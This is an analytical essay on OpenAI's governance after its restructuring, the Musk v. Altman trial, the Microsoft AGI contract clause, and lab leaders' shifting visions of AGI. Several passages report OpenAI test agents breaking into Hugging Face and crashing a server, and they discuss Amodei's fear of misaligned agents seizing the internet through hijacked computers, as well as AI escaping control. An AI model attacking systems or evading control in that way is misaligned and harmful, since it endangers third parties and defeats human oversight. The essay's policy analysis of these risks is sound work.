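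The nonprofit did give up the profit cap. As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all of it with a 100-fold cap, and would be paid first, up to their limit of $1 trillion.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the 26% stake is better for the nonprofit until the total passes about $1.35 trillion. After that, the cap is better, and the gap keeps growing. The nonprofit traded a claim on most of the wealth from a successful AGI for a larger share of the wealth from a merely successful company. However, the Foundation also has a warrant that would narrow the gap by giving it the right to more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years.

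The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is headquartered and incorporated, obtained 20 concessions before they let the reorganisation go ahead. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. On other matters they may weigh the mission against investors' interests. When OpenAI revised its plans in May 2025, Not For Private Gain had warned that the mission would be diluted in this way and that AGI would no longer belong to the nonprofit by default.

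The Foundation can enforce the mission by replacing directors, or by using its Safety and Security Committee to stop the release of a model. Two American state attorneys general can enforce their agreements with OpenAI. Delaware law also lets stockholders with large enough holdings sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but it gives no such right to the people who are supposed to benefit. Those people therefore depend mainly on the Foundation and the two attorneys general to enforce the mission.

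The Foundation would have difficulty enforcing anything because its directors are largely supervising themselves. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The committee does have real power, since Kolter has testified that it twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no resistance.

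The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder case. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a test of its models but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyberattack tests three days later. Not For Private Gain says these decisions may have broken the rule about considering only the mission. They may have, but people who cared only about the mission could also have misjudged the danger. OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew at the time, and there is no public sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

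### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce the promise in court. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and in 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the company. According to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused them of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He sought Altman's removal from the board and damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) puts the damages sought at up to $134 billion. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers said that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit company, provided he controlled it, and that he was now trying to help his own AI company, xAI.

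The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman testified that the founders hadn't thought any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

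The jurors answered questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations, so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to limit itself to a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position would have noticed the change.

They also see the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a charity to its purpose. Few people have both the money and the legal standing to sue, and the one who did owned a competitor. The trial was still useful to the public because it produced Kolter's account of the safety committee.

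A ruling on the mission would have raised another difficulty. The court would have needed to know what "benefits all of humanity" requires.

### What "benefit" could mean

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which advised the company on its charitable work, warned that "all" too often ends up meaning "some". Tech Policy Press published a call for OpenAI to define "benefit all of humanity" in the new company's legal charter. The phrase could plausibly mean that every person gains, that total gains exceed total losses, or that everyone has a say in what happens.

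Suppose the world consists of three groups of equal size: people who own shares in AI companies, office workers and farmers. The table shows how each of three plans for introducing AGI would change a typical person's yearly income.

| Plan | Shareholder | Office worker | Farmer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$3,000 |
| Fast | +$30,000 | −$3,000 | −$2,000 | +$25,000 |
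| Taxed | −$1,000 | +$4,000 | +$4,000 | +$7,000 |

If every person has to gain, only the slow plan qualifies. The fast plan produces by far the largest total, but two thirds of people lose under it. If the groups vote according to their incomes, the taxed plan beats each of the others by two to one.

None of the definitions is satisfactory alone. Requiring every person to gain would have ruled out electric light, because candle makers lost business. Adding up gains and losses would let a company claim to benefit humanity while making most people poorer, as long as the total gains were larger than the losses. Voting protects the majority but allows it to treat everyone else badly.

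An economist might defend the fast plan on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers. If each shareholder gave $4,000 to an office worker and $3,000 to a farmer, the worker and the farmer would each end up $1,000 better off, as under the slow plan, and the shareholder would still be $23,000 ahead. This is a good argument for the fast plan with compensation, but without compensation the workers and farmers end up worse off.

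Altman's principles draw on all three definitions. He wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", he believes that "society as a whole will benefit" from giving people AI, and he wants democratic processes for key decisions. These aims are compatible as long as AGI makes everyone richer and nobody objects. When they conflict, the mission doesn't determine which should take priority, and OpenAI could defend any of the three plans as faithful to it.

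### Does humanity have an objective?

Some critics think a better definition wouldn't help, because humanity doesn't want any one thing. Suppose the same three groups have to decide whether the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money on curing diseases, helping people whose jobs AI affects, or protecting society from AI's dangers. All three are among the Foundation's real priorities.

- Shareholders prefer protection, then diseases, then jobs.
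- Office workers prefer jobs, then protection, then diseases.
- Farmers prefer diseases, then jobs, then protection.

Protection beats diseases by two votes to one, diseases beat jobs by two to one, and jobs beat protection by two to one. Each group's ranking is sensible, but the combined ranking is circular, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting system can't remove every problem of this kind. Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking can always prevail.

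Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Curing diseases is the obvious choice if farmers would die without the cures and the others have only weak preferences. But to take the strength of preferences into account, somebody has to compare one person's gain with another's. An extra $1,000 probably matters more to a poor farmer than to a rich shareholder, but OpenAI can't use the theorem to work out how much more.

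*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that human morality is plural and depends on context and history, so the idea of a universally moral AI is ill-defined. Language models learn from records of threats and unequal bargains as well as cooperation. According to the paper, training can change which of these patterns a model tends to follow but can't remove the others.

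Even people who disagree about many things would nearly all prefer not to die in an engineered pandemic, and under Arrow's first condition, a group can act on a preference that everyone shares. A promise to avoid catastrophes therefore makes sense even if humanity has no complete set of goals. It is a much smaller promise than OpenAI's, because people who agree on avoiding extinction can still disagree about how to divide a trillion dollars.

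Democracies face Arrow's theorem too, and they manage with imperfect voting systems, courts and constitutions. The theorem is a bigger problem for a company that hopes to discover what humanity wants and then provide it than for people who want a fair procedure they can use again when they change their minds. *How AI Fails Us* makes this serious point when it parodies OpenAI's mission as "universal central planning".

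### Receiving benefits and holding power

If OpenAI chose the taxed plan without consulting anyone, each farmer would still receive $4,000, but OpenAI could cancel the payment the next year and the farmers couldn't stop it. People who receive benefits but have no power depend on the goodwill of those who have it. Brynjolfsson had the same worry about workers replaced by machines.

Altman writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". The Decoder points out that he doesn't present a variety of competing providers as an alternative. He offers access, which OpenAI can provide while remaining a central supplier. Access gives people some power, because a small firm with a capable AI can take on work that once needed a large one. But OpenAI would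 still set the price, decide what the model refuses to do and choose when to withdraw it. Altman says AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions alone, but he doesn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over.

Much safety research aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI always tries to do what its operators want. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies in the transition to artificial general intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that an intent-aligned AGI would be catastrophically dangerous because of the power it would give its operators. He thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse that power eventually, which could lead to a permanent dictatorship or even human extinction.

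A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and any of them may refuse. An AGI that could do their work and always obeyed would remove that protection. Even if its first operators meant well, control could pass to others through an election, a theft or a boardroom dispute. Making AGI reliably obedient would therefore not fulfil OpenAI's mission, and could make that mission easier to defeat.

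Friederich's argument is strongest if one organisation has a long lead. If several rival companies and governments had AGIs of similar ability, each could resist the others, though a group of rivals could still dominate everyone else. His prediction of almost certain abuse also assumes that no law or institution would restrain the operators for long. This is hard to establish because the kind of AGI he has in mind doesn't yet exist, but even a moderate chance of permanent dictatorship would be a serious concern.

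He proposes that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should develop it over generations, aiming for an AGI that lives in "symbiosis" with people and isn't under any operator's command. An AGI that can refuse a tyrant, however, can also refuse an engineer trying to correct a fault. A conventional safety researcher might prefer an obedient system whose operators need permission from several independent bodies. That would still distribute power, but it would place the safeguards in human institutions, where people can inspect and change them.

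### Is the promise worth having?

A vague promise can still give people a standard by which to judge a company, and OpenAI's promise has had practical effects. The attorneys general had a say in the restructuring, and obtained 20 concessions, only because OpenAI had bound itself to a charitable purpose.

The promise would be a better standard if it were easier to tell when OpenAI had broken it. The agreements require the company to publish an annual progress report, and Not For Private Gain has listed what the first one should cover. The list includes when the safety committee has delayed a model, what resources the committee has, and how OpenAI would help a rival close to AGI. Readers can check these things without first agreeing on what benefits humanity.

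OpenAI's defenders can also point out that a charity still controls the company, but the charity's formal right to dismiss the chief executive gives it little power if the employees would leave with him. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman because it had lost confidence in his candour. Within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and the staff, he was back and most of the board had gone.

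The restructuring has given the Foundation another reason to hesitate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. A safety decision that halved the company's value would cost the Foundation more than $80 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", which suggests that he doesn't see oversight as its main job.

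Outside investors may weaken the nonprofit's control further. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that if the company's structure lowered the share price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change their terms. Anthropic similarly has a trust to protect its mission, but a large enough majority of investors can terminate the trust. Lévesque concludes that leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, resolve conflicts "in favor of financial interest". The two delays that Kolter described are small exceptions if they cost the company money.

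The remaining defence is that people can design ways to share the money. The best-known design is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company signs a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose a company promises half of all profits above 1% of world output. If world output were $100 trillion and the company made $3 trillion, it would give away $1 trillion, half of the $2 trillion above the threshold. That is about $125 for each of eight billion people. The promise has a low expected cost to the company while such profits seem unlikely.

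It is hard to hold a company to a windfall clause once the profits arrive. OpenAI's profit cap worked on the same principle, and it didn't last long enough to matter. In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured and let them own shares with uncapped returns. A windfall clause would need to be much harder to cancel than the cap was, and enforceable by an outside body.

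In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved, without waiting for a windfall. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. After the first such rise, the fund could own 7% of a company worth one and a half times as much, slightly more than doubling the value of its stake. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists nonprofits, communities and research on AI's economic impact as possible recipients, and Anthropic says it might also pay particular groups of people directly.

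At Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation on its first day on the stock market, 5% of the company is worth about $87 billion. That could do a great deal of good if the fund spent it on cheap vaccines, for example, but it is only $11 for each person alive. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion is about $21 per person. Both figures are the value of shares, not money given away. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, most of it before it received its shares, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum is less than 1% of its wealth. American law would require it to spend about 5% if it were a private foundation, but it isn't.

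The Anthropic fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic would choose the recipients, and they would have no vote in how it develops AI. OpenAI has discussed a different approach with the American government. Under the plan that Quartz (2026) describes, the major American AI companies would each put 5% of their shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. Voters could at least replace the politicians responsible for such a fund, but if it paid only Americans, it would leave out about 96% of humanity.

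## The Microsoft contract that gave AGI a legal effect

From 2019 to 2026, AGI was also a term in a contract worth billions of dollars. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology. The two companies therefore had to agree on what AGI meant and who could declare it. They first relied on a definition, then on a sum of money, then on a panel of experts, and finally mostly on dates.

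### A safeguard that seemed to cost nothing

The clause was meant to prevent a single investor from controlling AGI. OpenAI's founders had already quarrelled about that danger in 2017, when Musk wanted initial control of a planned for-profit company. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email in which co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". By 2023 Musk had the same worry about Microsoft, and texted that it might gain "de facto control over AGI".

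According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The rights Microsoft was giving up therefore seemed unlikely ever to matter.

The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its test, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This test is hard to apply. Suppose a system can prepare company accounts better than any accountant, but the law still requires a human accountant to do the job. OpenAI could say the system outperforms accountants, and Microsoft could reply that it hasn't replaced any. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the similar problem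 of whether anyone can measure such performance before people use the system in the real world.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because that would free its later technology from Microsoft's claims, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay. Since OpenAI's board made the decision, the vagueness of the term favoured OpenAI. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers, so using this advantage to cut Microsoft off would have been risky.

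### A price for AGI

The companies added a financial test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's account of documents OpenAI gave to investors. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the test supplemented the charter's definition, and OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

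The test makes sense as a repayment term. Microsoft and the other early investors had agreed to a limit on their returns, and OpenAI couldn't cut Microsoft off until its systems could earn enough to reach that limit. The test makes much less sense as a measure of intelligence, because the companies could have made AGI easier to reach by lowering the limit, without improving any machine.

They could also have made it harder. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, which GeekWire describes, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment and showed an annual increase of 20% starting in 2025. After four such increases the return would be

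$$\$92\text{ billion} \times 1.2^4 \approx \$191\text{ billion}.$$

If the profit test rose at the same rate, a system would have needed to earn about twice as much to count as AGI in 2029 as in 2025.

The new test favoured Microsoft, since OpenAI's board would have had trouble defending an early declaration of AGI while the company was losing money. But because the test was about the *ability* to generate $100 billion, OpenAI could still have argued that a forecast was enough, and Microsoft could have objected that the money had not yet been generated.

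*Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites the profit threshold as a reminder that AGI can function as "a legal and contractual mechanism". The threshold would not have worked as a safety warning, though, because a dangerous model that OpenAI kept inside the company might not have met it.

### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, but it could threaten Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that talks between the companies lasted nearly a year, caused significant tension and were the main obstacle to the new structure.

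Both chief executives had meanwhile played down the term. According to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking" and said that the real test would be the world economy growing at 10%. That test would have suited Microsoft because it might never be met. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes AGI as a contested concept that rival parties interpret in their own favour, and Nadella's proposal is a good example.

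Under a new agreement the companies reached in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut it off from OpenAI's best systems. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* concluded that AGI had become a "bargaining chip".

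OpenAI was still paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would end when the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, the panel's decision would end payments of about $10 billion a year. OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but OpenAI now had to convince outsiders.

The deal still contained the clause that was supposed to keep AGI away from Microsoft, but it also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* described Microsoft as a new entrant in the race.

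On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it (OpenAI, 2026). Investors learned little from this because the companies hadn't published the definition. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, the panel could still reject that declaration, and both companies had the same interests as before.

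The statement came out on the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's money might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. Under the final terms, according to GeekWire, a "Mandatory Funding Event" would force Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days, but the definition of that event is withheld from the public filing.

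If the event is AGI, OpenAI had a second reason to declare it early, because it would receive Amazon's money as well as stop paying Microsoft its share. The two contracts might also have defined AGI differently, in which case OpenAI could have reached it under Amazon's contract but not under Microsoft's.

### Dates and a cap

The companies amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. The main changes to Microsoft's position were these:

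| Microsoft's terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI (2026) described the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The payments end on a set date or when they reach a cap, reportedly $38 billion, and neither company can change the amount by declaring or denying AGI. The announcement doesn't mention the panel, so AGI may still affect Microsoft's access to research methods.

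Under the October terms, Microsoft would have had good reason to ask whether Brockman's "AGI era" remark in September 2026 was a formal declaration. After the April amendment, such a declaration would not have changed what OpenAI owed.

The history supports the critics who say that a vague threshold gives power to whoever can declare it. In 2019 OpenAI's board held that power, and each substantial revision of the contract reduced the board's discretion, first with a profit figure, then with outside experts and finally with dates. In return, OpenAI got concessions, including a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

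Pressure to settle the matter also grew as AGI seemed closer. The prospect of AGI ending the deal had seemed like fantasy in 2019, but it was now a serious obstacle to planning. After the October agreement, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI wasn't making new deals that would stop when it arrived.

### The commercial explanation

The companies also had ordinary reasons to change the contract. OpenAI already had cloud deals with Google and Amazon, and Foley thinks that with the April amendment Microsoft officially approved what was already happening. An analyst Foley quotes expected the change to "help distract regulators" who were worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

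Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI too. OpenAI's commitments made up about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, which worried some investors because OpenAI wasn't yet profitable. The company had also started working with Anthropic, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft was building its own frontier models.

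These reasons explain the end of exclusivity very well. They explain the new payment terms less completely, since Microsoft could have given up its exclusive licence and still left the panel to decide when the payments stopped. But that change had a commercial reason too. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and buyers would want to know how long it would be paying a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft. They could not know this if the payments lasted until a panel decided that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The vagueness of AGI was itself a commercial problem, so the two explanations are compatible.

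Even so, the case is weak evidence on whether safety researchers should prepare for AGI, but much better evidence against using AGI as a legal trigger. The companies dropped a term that made their finances hard to predict, and AGI could be dangerous even if nobody can write a good contract about it.

Fixed dates also didn't solve the problem the clause was meant to solve. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, however powerful they become. Other companies can get access too, which gives some protection against control by one investor. But the public was never a party to the contract, and the two companies could bargain away a safeguard meant for everyone.

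### What a workable trigger would need

Insurers have had similar trouble with hurricanes. They use catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments but lose money if a specified disaster happens. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal dispute over what the bond covered. Reuters reports that such bonds have since moved towards triggers that are easy to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place.

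Neither side can influence the wind, and both can check the measurement. But wind speed is only a rough guide to damage, since a slow storm can flood a city without setting off the trigger. Computing power has similar strengths and weaknesses as a trigger for AI. The October 2025 agreement limited the computing power for any model that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology before a declaration of AGI. Engineers can count the calculations used to train a model, but better methods can produce a more dangerous model from fewer calculations, so somebody would have to keep revising the limit.

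Drug companies use another kind of trigger. When one buys a company with an experimental drug, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. Deciding whether a drug is safe and effective takes judgment, but the agency has an established procedure and doesn't work for either company. A somewhat vague threshold can therefore work if the parties trust whoever applies it. OpenAI and Microsoft's panel might have worked this way if the two companies had published its members, its criteria and a deadline for decisions.

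Without such a procedure, the question could end up in court. The judge in Musk's lawsuit was able to avoid it. The Information reports that she told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and barred the lawyers from detailing the risks of AGI, because the dispute was about a charitable trust. A judge deciding whether Microsoft still had rights to a new model would have had to define AGI.

OpenAI had financial reasons to declare AGI early because a declaration would free it from obligations. A safety law under which AGI triggered inspections or a halt to training would give developers a reason to say they hadn't reached it yet. The panel could only verify a claim that OpenAI had chosen to make, which was adequate when OpenAI wanted to make one. A regulator would need the power to start an assessment itself and to test unreleased models.

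The assessment would also have to happen early enough. A test based on profits, or on how much human work a system has replaced, can produce a clear result only after the system is in wide use. Tests for particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, can take place before release, and the law can state in advance what a developer must do if a model passes them.

The law would also have to set the tests in advance. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and The Decoder reports that they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. A company can set itself a goal like that, but if reaching it triggered a legal duty, the company could wait to see what it had built and then choose a definition that excluded it.

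## Lab leaders' visions of the future, from the 2024 essays to the 2026 call for limits

The people who run the AI labs describe the future they are working towards, and everyone else tends to argue about it in their terms. OpenAI, for example, plans to define an autonomous researcher only once it has built one. In September 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in his essay "The Intelligence Age" that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". The next month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan in "Machines of Loving Grace". By the end of 2026 both men were asking for limits on AI. A sceptic could say that the labs set the terms of the debate both when they promise benefits and when they call for restraint.

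### The politics of imagined futures

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays using the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a vision of a good future that depends on science and technology. A society shares the vision, its institutions support it, and people in authority act it out in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, developed the concept by comparing countries. South Korea, for example, built its picture of national development around nuclear energy. Someone who accepted that picture might take an objection to a reactor as an objection to the country's progress.

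Barkett thinks chief executives' essays now play a similar role. Altman's promises carry weight because he heads the company building the technology, and they would get little notice if an anonymous blogger made them. The difference from South Korea is that voters can't remove Altman as they can a government.

Barkett accepts the simpler explanation that the essays reassure investors and regulators, but finds it incomplete. In Barkett's view, the essays also help create the role of steward of humanity's technological future, which the executives then fill.

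### Four rhetorical moves

Both essays open with what Barkett calls self-exemption, in which an author rejects grand prophecy and then engages in it. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most mental illness and an "eternal 1991", in which liberal democracy has won for good. Altman admits in one sentence that the story won't be entirely positive, then returns to the "tremendous" upside.

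Altman also makes AGI look inevitable. He lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and then describes "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if history had always been heading there. He sums up the research behind modern AI as "deep learning worked". Barkett wrongly calls this a passive construction, but is right that it leaves out everyone who chose to fund and build the systems. Amodei applies a similar idea to politics. He thinks that democracy and the rule of law are where "humanity was already headed" and that AI can get people there faster.

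The essays also acknowledge risks without changing their forecast. Altman raises the loss of jobs, but says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. This is a reasonable point about later generations, but it is little guide to what happened to the lamplighters themselves.

Both essays imply that their authors' companies are indispensable. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people building AI. Amodei's essay names Anthropic only twice, but the future it describes can't happen unless somebody builds what Anthropic is trying to build.

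### What two essays can show

Barkett's main evidence is the similarity of the essays. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with different cultures, and their leaders write very differently, so they had reasons to describe different futures. Barkett infers that the shared structure comes at least partly from the companies' position. Imitation or common market pressures could also explain it, as Barkett concedes.

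The sample is two texts, and one person interpreted them. Barkett proposes judging whether an author's admission of risk is more than decoration by whether it narrows the claims that follow. The test is sensible, but readers could disagree about the answer. Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and a lack of data. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and a reader could argue that the limits are why he doesn't predict more. Barkett thinks they mostly make the optimism look calculated, since Amodei then says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period. Having a second person interpret the texts independently would have shown how much the result depends on the interpreter.

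The paper also makes no comparison with other kinds of writing. A charity's appeal for malaria nets, for example, describes a terrible problem, admits some difficulties and presents the charity as part of the solution. If most such appeals share these features, finding them in Altman's essay reveals more about persuasive writing in general than about AGI.

Barkett acknowledges having no data on readers. The essays may have made other futures harder for people to imagine, or people may have dismissed them. Barkett argues that the forecasts are no substitute for a wider public decision about what to build, but does not claim that they are wrong.

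### Deep hype and venture capital

*The Compulsory Imaginary* says little about the money behind the essays, but *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* makes it central. Ordinary hype promises a product soon, and disappointment follows if the product doesn't work. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise and investors can keep believing it. The paper contrasts this with insulin, whose purpose was so definite that failure would have been obvious and hard to recover from.

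According to the paper, venture capitalists speculate in four ways. They imagine future markets, put money into companies without profits, bet on technology that doesn't exist yet, and claim an ethical role by backing projects that are supposed to protect humanity's future, such as AI safety.

Investors can have good reason to back a promise they think will probably fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into a company that has a 2% chance of becoming worth 100 times as much and will otherwise fail. The stake is worth $20 million on average, so the fund should buy it. A vague promise also makes it hard for a sceptic to show that the chance is zero rather than 2%.

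This explains early investment in AGI better than it explains the situation in late 2026. The paper describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, which is hard to maintain now that the technology has produced systems like Astra. Some of the promises have also become easier to check. In 2024 Amodei predicted 5 to 10 years of rapid medical progress, starting whenever powerful AI arrived. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which means by 2036 at the latest. He wrote "could", so he didn't promise that it would happen, but people will be able to see whether it did.

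### From abundance to restraint

Amodei's emphasis had shifted by January 2026, when he published a 19,000-word essay on how humanity could survive AI's "adolescence". According to Semafor, he thought AI might soon be "better than humans at essentially everything" and could plausibly seize power, help autocrats or enable individuals to make bioweapons. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the measures Anthropic had supported, such as transparency laws, were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he now wanted mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

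By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

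His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

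Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause meant for research. But the 2023 letter also called for using the time to write safety rules and set up outside audits, and by November Amodei was asking Congress for audits. Rules take years to agree on, and people could have started drafting them before models became dangerous.

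OpenAI's leaders were moving the same way. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that limits on how intelligent a model should be were a main topic at The Curve, an October conference in Berkeley for lab executives, non-profit leaders and officials.

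### OpenAI's two principles

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman turned that idea into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested two principles for all frontier labs. The first would set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second would require a lab to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

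The reasoning differs from the standard safety argument, in which the danger comes from a machine's goals diverging from people's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose a perfectly aligned system recommends a change to the world's banking rules for reasons no economist can follow. People can accept or reject the change, but they can't really judge it. On this view, solving alignment isn't enough to fulfil OpenAI's mission.

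Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. In 2024 Altman had described superintelligence as a settled outcome, but now he was saying that people might be right not to build it.

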